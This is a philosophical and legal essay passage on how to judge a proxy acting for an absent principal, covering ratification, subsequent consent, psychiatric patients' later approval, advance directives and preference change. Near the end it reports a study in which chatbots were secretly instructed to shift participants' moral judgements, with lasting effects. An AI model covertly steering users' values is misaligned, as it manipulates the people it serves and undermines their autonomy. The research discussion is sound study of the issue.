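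In law, ratification matters when an agent has acted without authority. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes Section 4.01, which defines ratification as affirming an earlier act, giving it the same effect as if the agent had been authorised. Ana's statement "I'm glad you sold it" is ratification in the sense used here, but the sale would not need ratification in law if it was within the proxy's authority.

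Legal ratification has its own conditions. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts and be specific about the conduct she accepts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, similarly requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events.

DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. The court held that the client's actions did not clearly amount to ratification, because nothing in the paperwork indicated that accepting the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

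Even a valid ratification is weak evidence that the proxy judged the principal's wishes correctly. DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, since the principal can see how the market has moved before choosing. A principal may also ratify only to avoid a larger loss. Suppose Ana's proxy had authority only to rent out the house, but sold it for $400,000. Whatever Ana wanted in month eight, she has good reason to ratify if prices have fallen by a fifth when she returns, and good reason to refuse if they have risen by a fifth. Ratifying can supply the authority the proxy lacked, but it doesn't change what she wanted in month eight.

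Ratification also doesn't necessarily clear the agent. If it were all-or-nothing, Ana would give up her claims against the proxy by accepting the sale. DeMott thinks this could be unfair to principals and reports that legal systems tend to soften the effect somewhat.

Countries differ on when a principal must have legal capacity to ratify her agent's act. In the United States, she needs it only when she ratifies, so a patient who has recovered could adopt something her agent did while she was ill. English and Scots law also require her to have had capacity when the agent acted.

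### Acting for an absent person without instructions

Sometimes nobody has appointed a proxy. If Ana's pipes burst, a neighbour may call a plumber and hope that she will pay him back. Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code, *Agency without specific authorisation*, cover such helpers. In the translation by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, the helper must act as the principal's interests require, taking account of her "real or putative intent". An older translation has "real or presumed will", which makes it clearer that a helper who doesn't know what she wants has to work from what she can be presumed to want.

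Under section 683, the helper can recover his expenses if stepping in matched the principal's interest and her real or presumed will, and the section does not mention fault. Under section 678, he owes damages if stepping in went against her will and he ought to have realised it. If he has no right to expenses, she must hand over to him whatever she gained, under section 684 and the rules on unjust enrichment. If she ratifies what he did, he can claim his expenses instead.

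Suppose the neighbour spends €9,000 on a new roof, unaware that Ana, before leaving, had signed a contract to have the house demolished. On a plain reading, he can't recover the €9,000 as expenses, because the work went against her actual wishes. He owes no damages, because he had no way to know about the contract. If the demolition goes ahead, she may have no gain to hand over. But if she comes home, cancels the demolition and likes the roof, she can ratify the work and pay for it.

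The neighbour therefore bears the loss if he makes a reasonable mistake, whereas Ana generally bears it if her appointed proxy makes one. That difference seems fair, since she chose the proxy and nobody asked the neighbour to act.

The German sections do not specify the time at which the principal's will is judged. They suggest the time of the decision, since what the helper "ought to have realised" presumably depends on what he could know when he stepped in. But sections 678 and 683 concern the decision to take on her affairs at all, not each later step, so they are only a loose parallel to the sale of Ana's house. Under section 679, her wishes do not count if, without the helper, she would have failed to fulfil in time a duty that serves the public interest. Securing a wall that is about to fall on the pavement may be one such duty.

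A helper has to tell the principal as soon as he reasonably can and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for her decision. A neighbour who sold the house without trying to reach her would have a hard time defending himself.

### What Ana would have said on the telephone

The weakness of the decision-time standard is that it depends on wishes nobody observed, because nobody rang Ana in month eight. The proxy can insist that she would have said "sell", and Ana can insist that she would not have. Earlier messages and dated records may narrow the possibilities, but any answer is still an inference. Her wishes on return are much easier to discover, since one can ask her, though they may differ from her wishes in month eight.

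The imagined call has so far given Ana the facts that the proxy had. If she knew only what she had learned herself, she would be unaware of the buyer's offer, and her answer would be of little use. If she knew every fact, including some that nobody could have discovered, the sale could count as inaccurate even though the proxy understood her perfectly. Section 692 of the German Civil Code similarly allows people who store others' belongings to change the agreed method of storage if they can assume that the owner would approve on learning the facts.

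But the imagined call should include whatever a reasonable check would have turned up, because giving Ana only what the proxy knew would reward it for not checking. Suppose a notice on the fence announces a new railway station nearby, and the proxy never looks at it. Ana would have agreed to the sale without that information, but would have kept the house if she had known about the station. The Restatement has a comparable rule for agents seeking consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal. They must disclose the material facts that they know, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, except facts she already has or has said she doesn't want. The call should exclude facts that emerged after month eight, however important they became.

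How long the principal may think also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that some changes in people's answers deserve less weight because those people did not deliberate over all the information. Other people work out their preferences as they go, and their later answers may be the better guide.

The imagined Ana should probably get as much time to think as the real Ana would ordinarily take over a decision of this size, within the buyer's deadline. If the offer expired on Friday, the answer she would have reached by then counts, even if a month of thought would have reversed it. If she usually decides in ten minutes, she gets ten minutes. With much more time, the imagined Ana would be wiser than the real one, and the standard would become what Ana would want after ideal reflection.

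She might also have said, "I don't know, what do you think?" In that case she had no definite wish for the proxy to match, so calling either choice accurate would be false precision. The proxy can be judged only on whether it decided reasonably.

An unconscious patient raises a different problem. She has no current opinion about her treatment, so imagining a call to her also means imagining that she is competent to answer. She has presumably had no experiences that could change her mind, so her wishes at decision time are nearly the same as at departure, and the best guess is usually what she last wanted, applied to the new medical facts.

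### Whether a proxy should anticipate change

If the proxy's target is what Ana wants in month eight, it should consider whether she has already changed her mind. The law requires this to some extent. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Ana was selling in order to take a job in another city, and the proxy reads in month six that her employer has closed the office there, it has to consider that she may no longer want to sell. The fact that eight months have passed is probably not enough on its own to conclude that she has changed her mind, although it makes a change more likely.

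How likely must a change be before the proxy holds off? Let $d$ be the chance that Ana, who left willing to sell, now wants to keep the house. Let $L_s$ be the loss to her from a sale she doesn't want, and $L_k$ the loss from keeping a house she wants sold. Selling has the lower expected loss when

$$d\,L_s < (1-d)\,L_k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d < \frac{L_k}{L_s + L_k}$$

If an unwanted sale is four times as bad as an unwanted delay, the threshold is 20%. If there is a 30% chance that Ana has changed her mind, the proxy should therefore keep the house, even though she probably still wants to sell. A reasonable proxy will sometimes choose the option that is probably inaccurate, and scoring proxies only on accuracy would encourage them to sell in such cases.

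Predicting what Ana will want when she returns is a separate task. The proxy may know that people who spend a year abroad often want their old home back. This alone is not a reason to keep the house, because in month eight she doesn't yet have that wish. But she would have wanted to hear the prediction, so it belongs in the imagined call. She might have dismissed it and said "sell", or asked the proxy to find a tenant. The proxy should give the prediction as much weight as she would have. If it can't tell how she would have replied, renting out the house for a year would at least let her decide whether to sell.

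## Judging the proxy by what the returned principal wants

Some philosophers believe that if a principal like Ana returns and approves of what her proxy did, her approval can make the act permissible after the fact, much as advance permission would have. They call this subsequent consent.

The idea comes from debates about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (early 1970s), compares a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will one day see the sense in them. He calls this "future-oriented consent", meaning consent based on what the child will come to welcome. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a theory on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition that the person must consent explicitly, before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards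 to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter had excluded consent that somebody obtained by "warping" the person's preferences, or that rests on missing information or a logical error.

### From approval to acting rightly

Applied to Ana's house, the argument goes like this:

1. What happens to the house is for Ana to decide, so a proxy who sells it needs her consent.
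2. Consent after an act has the same moral force as consent before it.
3. On her return, Ana knows the relevant facts, reasons soundly, and has not had her preferences warped by anyone.
4. Ana approves of the sale.
5. Therefore the proxy acted rightly.

The argument is weaker in reverse. Ana's objection proves the proxy wrong only if the proxy needed her approval on return, and Carter doesn't require such approval when the person consented beforehand. If Ana signed a power of attorney that covered a sale, she had already met Carter's condition when she left.

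If the principal didn't consent beforehand, their objection should count for more, though it may still not be decisive. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an extract on John Stuart Mill, discusses his example of a bystander who pulls someone back as they are about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the person condemns the rescue, it would be wrong to interfere again. But the first interference remains justified, provided the bystander didn't know that the person would not consent.

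Most of the criticism has focused on the claim that later consent works like earlier consent. Van De Veer objected that the person might die before consenting, which would make the rightness of the act depend on luck. For example, if Ana's plane crashed on the way home, the proxy's act could be wrong only because she never got the chance to approve it.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that critics judge earlier and later consent by different rules. If we judge people by what they could reasonably expect, a proxy who had good reason to expect Ana's approval was justified, whatever happens to her plane. If we instead judge them by what actually happens, earlier consent depends on luck too, because a surgeon can be tricked into believing that a patient agreed to an operation.

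This is a fair defence of later consent. But if the proxy's reasonable expectation of Ana's approval justified the sale, the sale was already justified in month eight, and her actual answer in month fourteen adds nothing to that justification. Her answer can determine whether the sale was justified only if we judge the proxy by how things turn out.

Expected approval also can't justify overriding a refusal. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines Alfred, who has asked a friend to pierce his ear. Alfred loses his nerve on the day, as he always does, and the friend knows that he will later say it would have been fine to go ahead. Piercing his ear would still be wrong. Ana's case is easier for a defender of later consent, because she was out of reach in month eight and did not voice a refusal. But if she had privately turned against the sale in month five, whether she was dissenting depends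 on whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, which Dougherty leaves open.

### From approval to matching her earlier wishes

Suppose later approval really can justify what the proxy did. It doesn't follow that the proxy judged Ana's wishes correctly. To reach that conclusion, we would need a different argument:

1. On her return, Ana approves of the sale.
2. If she approves of it, she now wants what the proxy did.
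3. What she wants now is what she wanted in month eight.
4. Therefore the sale matched her wishes in month eight.

Chwang's account of consent gives us a reason to doubt that approving of something means wanting it. He imagines a prankster throwing his bag into a river, neither of them knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Chwang could be glad of the outcome and still demand compensation for his wet belongings, so being glad is not the same as consenting. He also describes a graduate student who cited a draft of his paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire to be cited, but he didn't mind, and told the student so. He thinks consent amounts to not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation.

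If Chwang is right, Ana could consent to the sale when she returns without ever having wanted it. Her saying "It's all right, I won't make a fuss" may excuse the proxy, but it is very weak evidence of what she wanted in month eight.

The assumption that her wishes stayed the same is a bigger problem, because that is what she and the proxy disagree about. Anyone who treats her verdict as proof that the proxy was wrong assumes that her wishes didn't change.

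John K. Davis, whose dissertation was *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking*, argues that when someone's preferences at different times conflict, she may have a third preference about which of them should prevail, and that respecting her autonomy means respecting the third. A person who is losing capacity may have formed it before the decision. This is the basis for precedent autonomy, the philosophical term for following a wish the patient had when she was competent. A person who is gaining capacity may form it after the decision, which is how Davis makes sense of subsequent consent. He thinks that for competent people, the latest preference is almost always the one to respect.

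On her return, Ana could say, "I wish I still had the house, but I wanted to sell it then, and you were right to go by that." If we asked her only whether she would have kept the house, we would record an objection and miss her approval of the proxy. It would be better to also ask whether the proxy was right to sell it, although she may be mistaken about what she wanted in month eight.

### Psychiatric patients' views after a month

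The psychiatrist Alan Stone called one justification for involuntary treatment the "thank you theory". If a patient lacks the capacity to refuse treatment that is likely to help, doctors may override the refusal, expecting the patient to thank them after recovering. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London studied how often patients later approve of having been treated.

Between February 2006 and June 2007, the researchers interviewed 200 people from 350 consecutive admissions to three general psychiatric wards. They found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment, which was either medication or the hospital stay itself. The interviewer judged capacity from the medical notes, a clinical interview and a structured test of whether the patient could understand the information, appreciate how it applied to them, reason about it and express a choice.

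The researchers returned when the patient left hospital or after a month, whichever came first, and interviewed 94 of the 115 again. The median gap was 27 days. They tested capacity first, then asked, "do you think the right decisions were taken on your behalf?"

| Capacity at follow-up | Patients | Answers counted | Answered "yes" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regained | 35 | 35 | 29 (83%) | 66% to 93% |
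| Not regained | 59 | 49 | 20 (41%) | 27% to 56% |

Approval did not clearly differ between patients detained under the Mental Health Act and those admitted informally. Of the 21 detained patients who regained capacity, 19 agreed that doctors had made decisions for them when they needed it, and 17 agreed that the decisions had been right for them. But 4 of the 20 who answered another question said that doctors had made decisions they wished the doctors had not made.

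Most patients who regained capacity accepted what the doctors had done, including patients who had been detained. This gives some support to the thank you theory, but the group was small, with 35 people from one hospital, and the researchers lost touch with 21 of the original 115 patients. If all 21 had regained capacity, the approval rate would have been 52% if they all disapproved and 89% if they all approved.

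These figures don't measure how well the doctors matched their patients' wishes. That would require knowing what each patient would have chosen at admission if capable, and none of them was capable then. A patient who would have refused medication in June but is glad of it in July looks the same in the results as one who would have agreed to it all along.

The recovered patient is arguably still the best source on what they would have wanted, because only about four weeks had passed and people's basic values don't usually change that fast. But the patient had also learned how the treatment turned out. Someone who would have refused a drug because of its side effects may be glad of it after finding that they were mild or that the drug worked.

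The difference between 83% and 41% is also hard to interpret. People may approve once they can think clearly, but those who regained capacity had presumably also responded better to treatment, so they had more reason to be pleased with it. The researchers suggest that the other patients' disapproval might have had some justification, since a month of treatment had not restored their capacity.

The capacity test may also have widened the gap. A patient who denies being ill will probably both do badly on "appreciation" and think the doctors were wrong. The test is supposed to assess how people decide, regardless of what they decide, but the two are hard to separate here.

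Patients may also have had reasons not to be frank. Some may have hoped that expressing approval would get them home sooner, and others may have found it hard to back down after a bitter argument with the staff. The researchers tried to limit this by stressing that they were independent of the clinical team.

Other studies have found lower approval. In a 1983 American study by Kane and colleagues, 69% of patients whose doctors judged them 80% improved thought two months later that it was fortunate they had been detained. When Priebe and colleagues asked British patients about an involuntary admission a year earlier, only 40% thought it was justified. Nobody knows how many of those patients had capacity when they answered, so the difference from 83% might reflect capacity, the passage of time or the hospitals involved.

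### Instructions against a later self

The thank you theory assumes that the later person is the better judge. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects his later self to be the worse judge. The Russian is a socialist who will one day inherit large estates, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as someone else.

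Suppose that in middle age he asks her to revoke it, and she refuses. His anger is not evidence that she misunderstood the young man, who had predicted it. If we judged her by the older man's verdict, we would have to call her refusal a mistake, although she did exactly what he had asked of her when he was young.

One reply is that the Russian is wrong about personal identity. If the older man were somebody else, the young one would have been giving away another person's land. Dougherty makes a related objection to the view that each stage of a life has its own moral standing. On that view, nobody could bind their future self with a promise, just as Alfred can't make a promise on somebody else's behalf. He adds that Parfit's "selves" last much longer than the day or so between Alfred's request and his refusal. Six months would rarely be enough to make Ana a different person either.

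The wife's position doesn't depend on that view of identity, though. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to be freed. Gerald Dworkin thinks the sailors may ignore Odysseus even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against.

Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's harder version of the Odysseus case, in which the song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants. Dougherty thinks the sailors would effectively be kidnapping him if they kept him tied up. But when he asked for a show of hands at a philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that they could. The disagreement is about whether Odysseus can cancel his earlier order. Either way, the sailors know what he wanted when he gave it.

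The proxy could treat Ana's objection on return in the same way only if she had given an equally clear instruction. These cases therefore show that a later verdict can lack authority, but not that it usually does.

### The contented patient with dementia

In dementia, the person who wrote the instructions may never recover enough to judge them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. He asks us to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

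Ronald Dworkin thinks the doctors should respect Margo's earlier refusal. People have experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, and critical interests, in having a life they consider good as a whole. On his view, the competent Margo had the right to decide what her critical interests required, including how her life should end. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, explains that this right covers decisions other people think are poor. If that right holds, the doctors can't treat her simply because treatment seems to be in her best interests. Dworkin had already asked, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), whether a patient's former capacity for self-respect still matters once she has lost any sense of her own dignity.

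The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that people often sign such documents knowing little about life with dementia, and that many care less than Ronald Dworkin supposes about the shape of their life as a whole. Margo now enjoys her days and no longer has the concerns behind the refusal, so Dresser would give priority to Margo's present interests.

Some later work partly supports each side. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that an instruction loses authority when the patient has only a weak psychological connection to the person who gave it. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes that we don't ordinarily consult what people used to care about when we work out what is good for them, and asks whether dementia should be an exception. Davis, who is closer to Ronald Dworkin here, thinks a former preference may still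 be the one to respect when someone's capacity is declining.

Suppose Margo's proxy agrees to the antibiotics, and Margo recovers and goes on enjoying herself. Her contentment isn't subsequent consent, because she doesn't understand the decision. It also doesn't show that the treatment matched her earlier wishes, since she had refused it in writing. Dresser could accept both points and still think the proxy did right.

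Margo is also a difficult case for the decision-time standard because, unlike an unconscious patient, she is awake and plainly likes being alive. To judge whether the proxy matched what she wanted when it acted, we first have to decide whether her enjoyment counts as a wish about treatment, and whether it could outweigh a refusal she can no longer understand.

### Being glad afterwards

A principal can also return with her full capacity, be reasonably glad of a decision, and still be a poor guide to whether it was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a principle that would make later gladness decisive. It holds that you should prefer an outcome now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you will then be no worse informed and no worse at judging value than you are now.

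Harman's counterexample is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it. That later preference would be reasonable, but she should still wait until she is older. A mother's love for her actual child gives her a good reason to be glad that the child exists, and the girl doesn't have that reason before she conceives. If she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would be glad of that too, so we can't use her gladness to judge which decision was better.

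Comparing how glad the principal would be after each choice doesn't help, because the worse choice can produce the stronger approval. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is just managing to balance work and family. A fifth child would leave her and the children considerably worse off. If she has the child anyway, she will be intensely glad she did, because she will love the child. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, since few people feel passionate about a prudent decision.

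Suppose Ana told her proxy not to take on any animals, and it adopted a puppy in the eighth month of her absence. She comes home, grows fond of the dog and can't bear to give it up. She has good reason to be glad, but the proxy still went against her instructions.

Harman doesn't think a defender of the return standard can rescue the principle by limiting it to cases that don't involve love, because once it has failed in general we have no reason to trust a narrower version. She does think that later gladness is usually a good reason to believe a choice was right, because people tend to be glad of what went well for them. It isn't a good reason when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

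Even then, it is a reason to believe the choice was good. If Ana is glad about the sale because it has gone well for her, she may be right that selling was wise, even though she would have refused to sell in month eight.

Ana's actual verdict is regret, and Harman leaves open whether someone can reasonably regret a choice that was right and also best in every way she should care about. Dougherty's example of Jessica suggests at least that regret doesn't prove an act was wrong. Jessica asks for a fashionable tattoo, and the tattooist knows that Jessica will regret it when fashions change. Dougherty thinks the tattooist may go ahead if Jessica will enjoy it for long enough. Her later regret would be sincere, but the tattoo was what she wanted when she asked for it.

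### Experiences that change what someone values

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for experiences that people can't fully understand until they have had them, and that may change what they care about most. Becoming a parent is the usual example. If an experience has changed someone's values, she will use her new values to judge the decision that led to it.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein applied this to nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, they were concerned about testing a nudge by whether people judge it legitimate afterwards. Someone whom a nudge has led into a transformative experience may sincerely approve of it, but only because her values have changed, and she might have objected beforehand.

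Ana's fourteen months away could be a transformative experience whatever the proxy did. She might leave thinking of the house as an investment and return strongly attached to having a home. Her objection to the sale would then reflect what she learned to value while she was away. If she learned to value it only in the last few months, her objection is not evidence of what she wanted in month eight.

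Ana's later view may deserve more weight because it comes from experience. She now knows what it is like to live without a settled home, which she may not have known in month eight. That is a good reason to consult her about her next house, and a reason to think that keeping this one might have been better for her. But it doesn't show that she would have asked the proxy to keep it.

Paul's point also raises a problem for the imagined telephone call. The proxy could have told Ana the price and the terms, but not what life without the house would be like for her. The call doesn't require that, because people make most large decisions without knowing what the result will feel like, and Ana would have had to do the same if she had been at home.

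### Weighing past, present and future selves

Under each standard so far, the proxy is judged by the principal's wishes on a single date. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values may change should take several dates into account. He began thinking about this when deciding whether to adopt a child, since his values then might have favoured one choice and his values as a parent another. He suggests that a person facing such a choice should regard herself as a group of selves with different values, like a corporate body. She then chooses using her current beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value each outcome.

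To see how this would work for Ana, let $u_8(x)$ be the value she places on option $x$ in month eight, and $u_{14}(x)$ the value she places on it when she returns. Leave out her wishes at departure to keep the sums short, and let $w$ be the weight on her returned self. The combined value is

$$U(x) = (1-w)\,u_8(x) + w\,u_{14}(x)$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives the decision-time standard, and setting $w = 1$ means judging the proxy entirely by what she wants on return. Suppose the proxy could have sold the house, rented it out or kept it empty for her.

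| Option | Value in month eight | Value on return | Combined value, $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Find a tenant | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Keep it empty | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, finding a tenant comes out best. This is a sensible way to choose when Ana can't be sure what she will want later, because a tenant gives her most of what she wants now and she still has the house when she comes back.

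The combined value is a poor way to score how accurately the proxy judged Ana. Finding a tenant was not her first choice in month eight and is not her first choice now. Yet a proxy that let the house would count as right, while one that sold it in month eight, as she would have told it to, would count as wrong. The result also depends on the weights, which Ana could dispute just as she could dispute the sale. Selling has the highest combined value if $w$ is below 0.3, and keeping the house empty has the highest if $w$ is above 0.7.

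The numbers are also harder to obtain than a verdict. To average the two columns, someone has to decide that a 10 in month eight means as much as a 10 in month fourteen. Ana may feel more strongly about everything when she gets home, or may just use bigger numbers. Asking her at either date which option she prefers doesn't show whether the two sets of numbers are comparable.

Pettigrew's proposal is about how to choose, so it would be unfair to fault it as a measure of accuracy. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he distinguishes the questions that changing preferences raise about rational choice from those they raise about autonomy, and he thinks philosophers have hardly considered the second kind. Whether a proxy did what the principal wanted is closer to a question about autonomy.

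His proposal also relies on the beliefs a person has when she chooses, so it leaves out facts that emerge later, as the imagined telephone call does.

Ana's answer on the call in month eight would already include whatever weight she gave her later self. If she cared about what she might want on her return, she would have said so, and perhaps asked for a tenant. If she gave her later self no weight and simply said "sell", a proxy that used $w = 0.5$ would have replaced her judgment with its own.

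## When the proxy's decision itself changed the principal

The sale itself can change what Ana values, but the weighted average above assumed that the proxy's decision would not affect her values on return. She may get used to living without the house, or miss it so much that she wants it more than she ever did while she owned it. The proxy may also persuade her that selling was right. In each case the change is real and her verdict is sincere, but she changed after month eight and because of the sale. Her verdict is therefore poor evidence of how well the proxy understood her.

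### Getting used to a loss

Ana heard nothing while she was away, so she can't have adapted to the sale by month fourteen. Suppose she wanted to keep the house in month eight and objects to the sale when she gets home. She then rents a flat near her work, and when a friend asks her again a year later, she says the sale was for the best. Her later approval doesn't vindicate the proxy, because it sold a house that she wanted to keep at the time.

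The opposite can happen much faster. Perhaps Ana would readily have said "sell" in month eight. Then she comes home, learns that strangers are living there, remembers the garden and feels she could never have agreed to sell. This change takes minutes, so it may be complete before anyone asks what she thinks of the sale.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote about both patterns in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they shift unintentionally to fit what is available. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning, where someone tries both options and comes to prefer one. He also describes counteradaptive preferences, where people want something because they can't have it. Ana's sudden love of the garden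 may be an example.

Elster criticised the idea that a society does well if people get what they want, because people with few options may have stopped wanting more. The same worry applies to a proxy that takes credit for Ana's contentment with her flat.

We can test for adaptation by offering the lost option again. If the buyer offers Ana the house at the price he paid and she eagerly accepts, her contentment was probably resignation. If she declines, she more likely prefers the flat now. But we can infer little about month eight from even a firm preference for the flat, because she may have acquired it by living there. The test is more useful if she was distraught about the sale. If she loses interest once she can have the house back, she probably wanted it because she had lost it.

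Researchers could estimate how common adaptation is by comparing principals whose proxies sold the house with principals whose proxies kept it. If the proxies had decided by coin toss and 80% of each group later approved, at most 20% of all principals would object to a sale and at most 20% to keeping the house. At least 60% would therefore have approved of either decision, though some of them would be people who never minded. But real proxies don't decide at random, and if they mostly sold for people who wanted to sell and kept for people who wanted to keep, good judgement alone could produce 80% approval in both groups.

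### Whether choosing changes preferences

Psychologists have studied a related effect for decades, in which people come to like what they have chosen. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate some household appliances, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had started close together. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance: turning down something good is uncomfortable, and people feel better if they decide it wasn't so good.

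In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that Brehm's design can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. For example, each participant might always value one mug at 6 and another at 4, but give each a rating that is a point too high or a point too low, with equal chance. One participant in four will rate both mugs 5, because the rating for the better mug is too low and the rating for the worse one is too high. An experimenter looking for close choices picks these people, and they all choose the mug they value at 6. When they rate the mugs again the errors are fresh, so the chosen mug averages 6 and the rejected one 4, and choosing appears to have caused the two-point gap.

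Chen and Risen's remedy was a comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing. In the mug example, this group shows the same two-point gap, even though its members haven't chosen yet. Subtracting one gap from the other gives zero, the correct effect of choosing.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe fifty years of results from Brehm's design and complain that researchers keep publishing new ones without addressing the flaw. The effect does seem to survive better controls. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled experiments that avoided the flaw and still found a moderate change. *Constructive Alignment* adds, based on its reading of the research, that such changes are most common when initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

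It is less clear that the effect occurs in people whose proxies chose for them. In an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed past too quickly to read. Their choices couldn't have reflected an existing preference, yet they later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, their ratings didn't rise. On this evidence, Ana's approval of the sale is unlikely to come from dissonance about a choice she never made, though she did choose the proxy and may want to think that she chose well. If the proxy is a person, the effect may well be stronger in the proxy, who sold the house and could become increasingly certain that Ana wanted it sold.

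Changes of this kind may also be brief. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two early experiments on how long they last. Frey and colleagues found that ratings of books spread apart immediately after the choice and stayed equally far apart for up to 30 minutes. Walster, who used jobs, found regret after 4 minutes, when ratings of the chosen job had fallen and ratings of the rejected one had risen. The usual effect appeared after 15 minutes, and there was no effect after 90. Chen and Risen's artefact alone would produce Frey's steady result, because participants make new errors whenever they rate again, but it can't easily explain Walster's. Both experiments covered minutes, whereas Ana's story covers months, so a lasting change in her is more likely to come from living with the result.

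Chen and Risen's point also applies more directly to Ana. Suppose she left a note saying that she didn't mind either way, the proxy sold, and she came home delighted. She may have preferred selling all along. The note may have been an imprecise account of what she wanted, like a rating of 5 for a mug worth 6, and a proxy who knew her well may have recognized this. Her delight would then reflect the proxy's accuracy rather than a change in her preference.

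### The proxy's account of its decision

When Ana comes home, the proxy is often the one who tells her what happened. It knows more about the sale than she does and has an interest in her approval. An honest explanation can change her mind by giving her facts, but a persuasive one can also change what she cares about.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a short conversation can shift people's moral judgements. They asked 53 participants to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below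 5.

Among the 26 people whose low ratings were targeted, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 about two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 among the 47 people who came back. Ratings in the neutral conversations did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

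This result has a similar problem to the one with the mugs. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings that were extreme by chance would have drifted that way without it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The effect was also narrow, since participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently.

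Other conversations have shorter-lived effects. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's value priorities moved sharply after they used a language model as a thinking partner, though the model neither named any values nor argued for a side. The shift had receded by the next task. This doesn't contradict Teng's study, which measured specific moral judgements rather than broad priorities. Ana's verdict is most open to influence just after the proxy has explained itself. Waiting a day would remove a temporary shift, but not a lasting one like those in Teng's study.

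*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI systems can disempower their users, sets out criteria for telling when a conversation has distorted someone's values. The criteria exclude cases where the user corrects a factual mistake or puts into words a value they already held. They also exclude genuine moral learning, in which the user adopts a new view after reflection and feels that it is their own. If the proxy tells Ana that the foundations were sinking and she then approves of the sale, she has corrected a factual mistake. Moral learning is harder to identify, because someone who hasn't noticed being persuaded may also feel that the new view is their own.

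A study of an AI proxy for medical decisions gives a small example of a principal moving towards the proxy. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 40 and over trained an agent to decide for them if they lost capacity. They told it which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from their care, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

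The agent's recommendation matched participants' first choice in 56 of the 75 decisions (75%). In nine of the other 19, participants later said they agreed with the agent, which raised agreement to 65 decisions (87%). The agent's accuracy therefore depends on whether the first answer or the later one counts as the ground truth.

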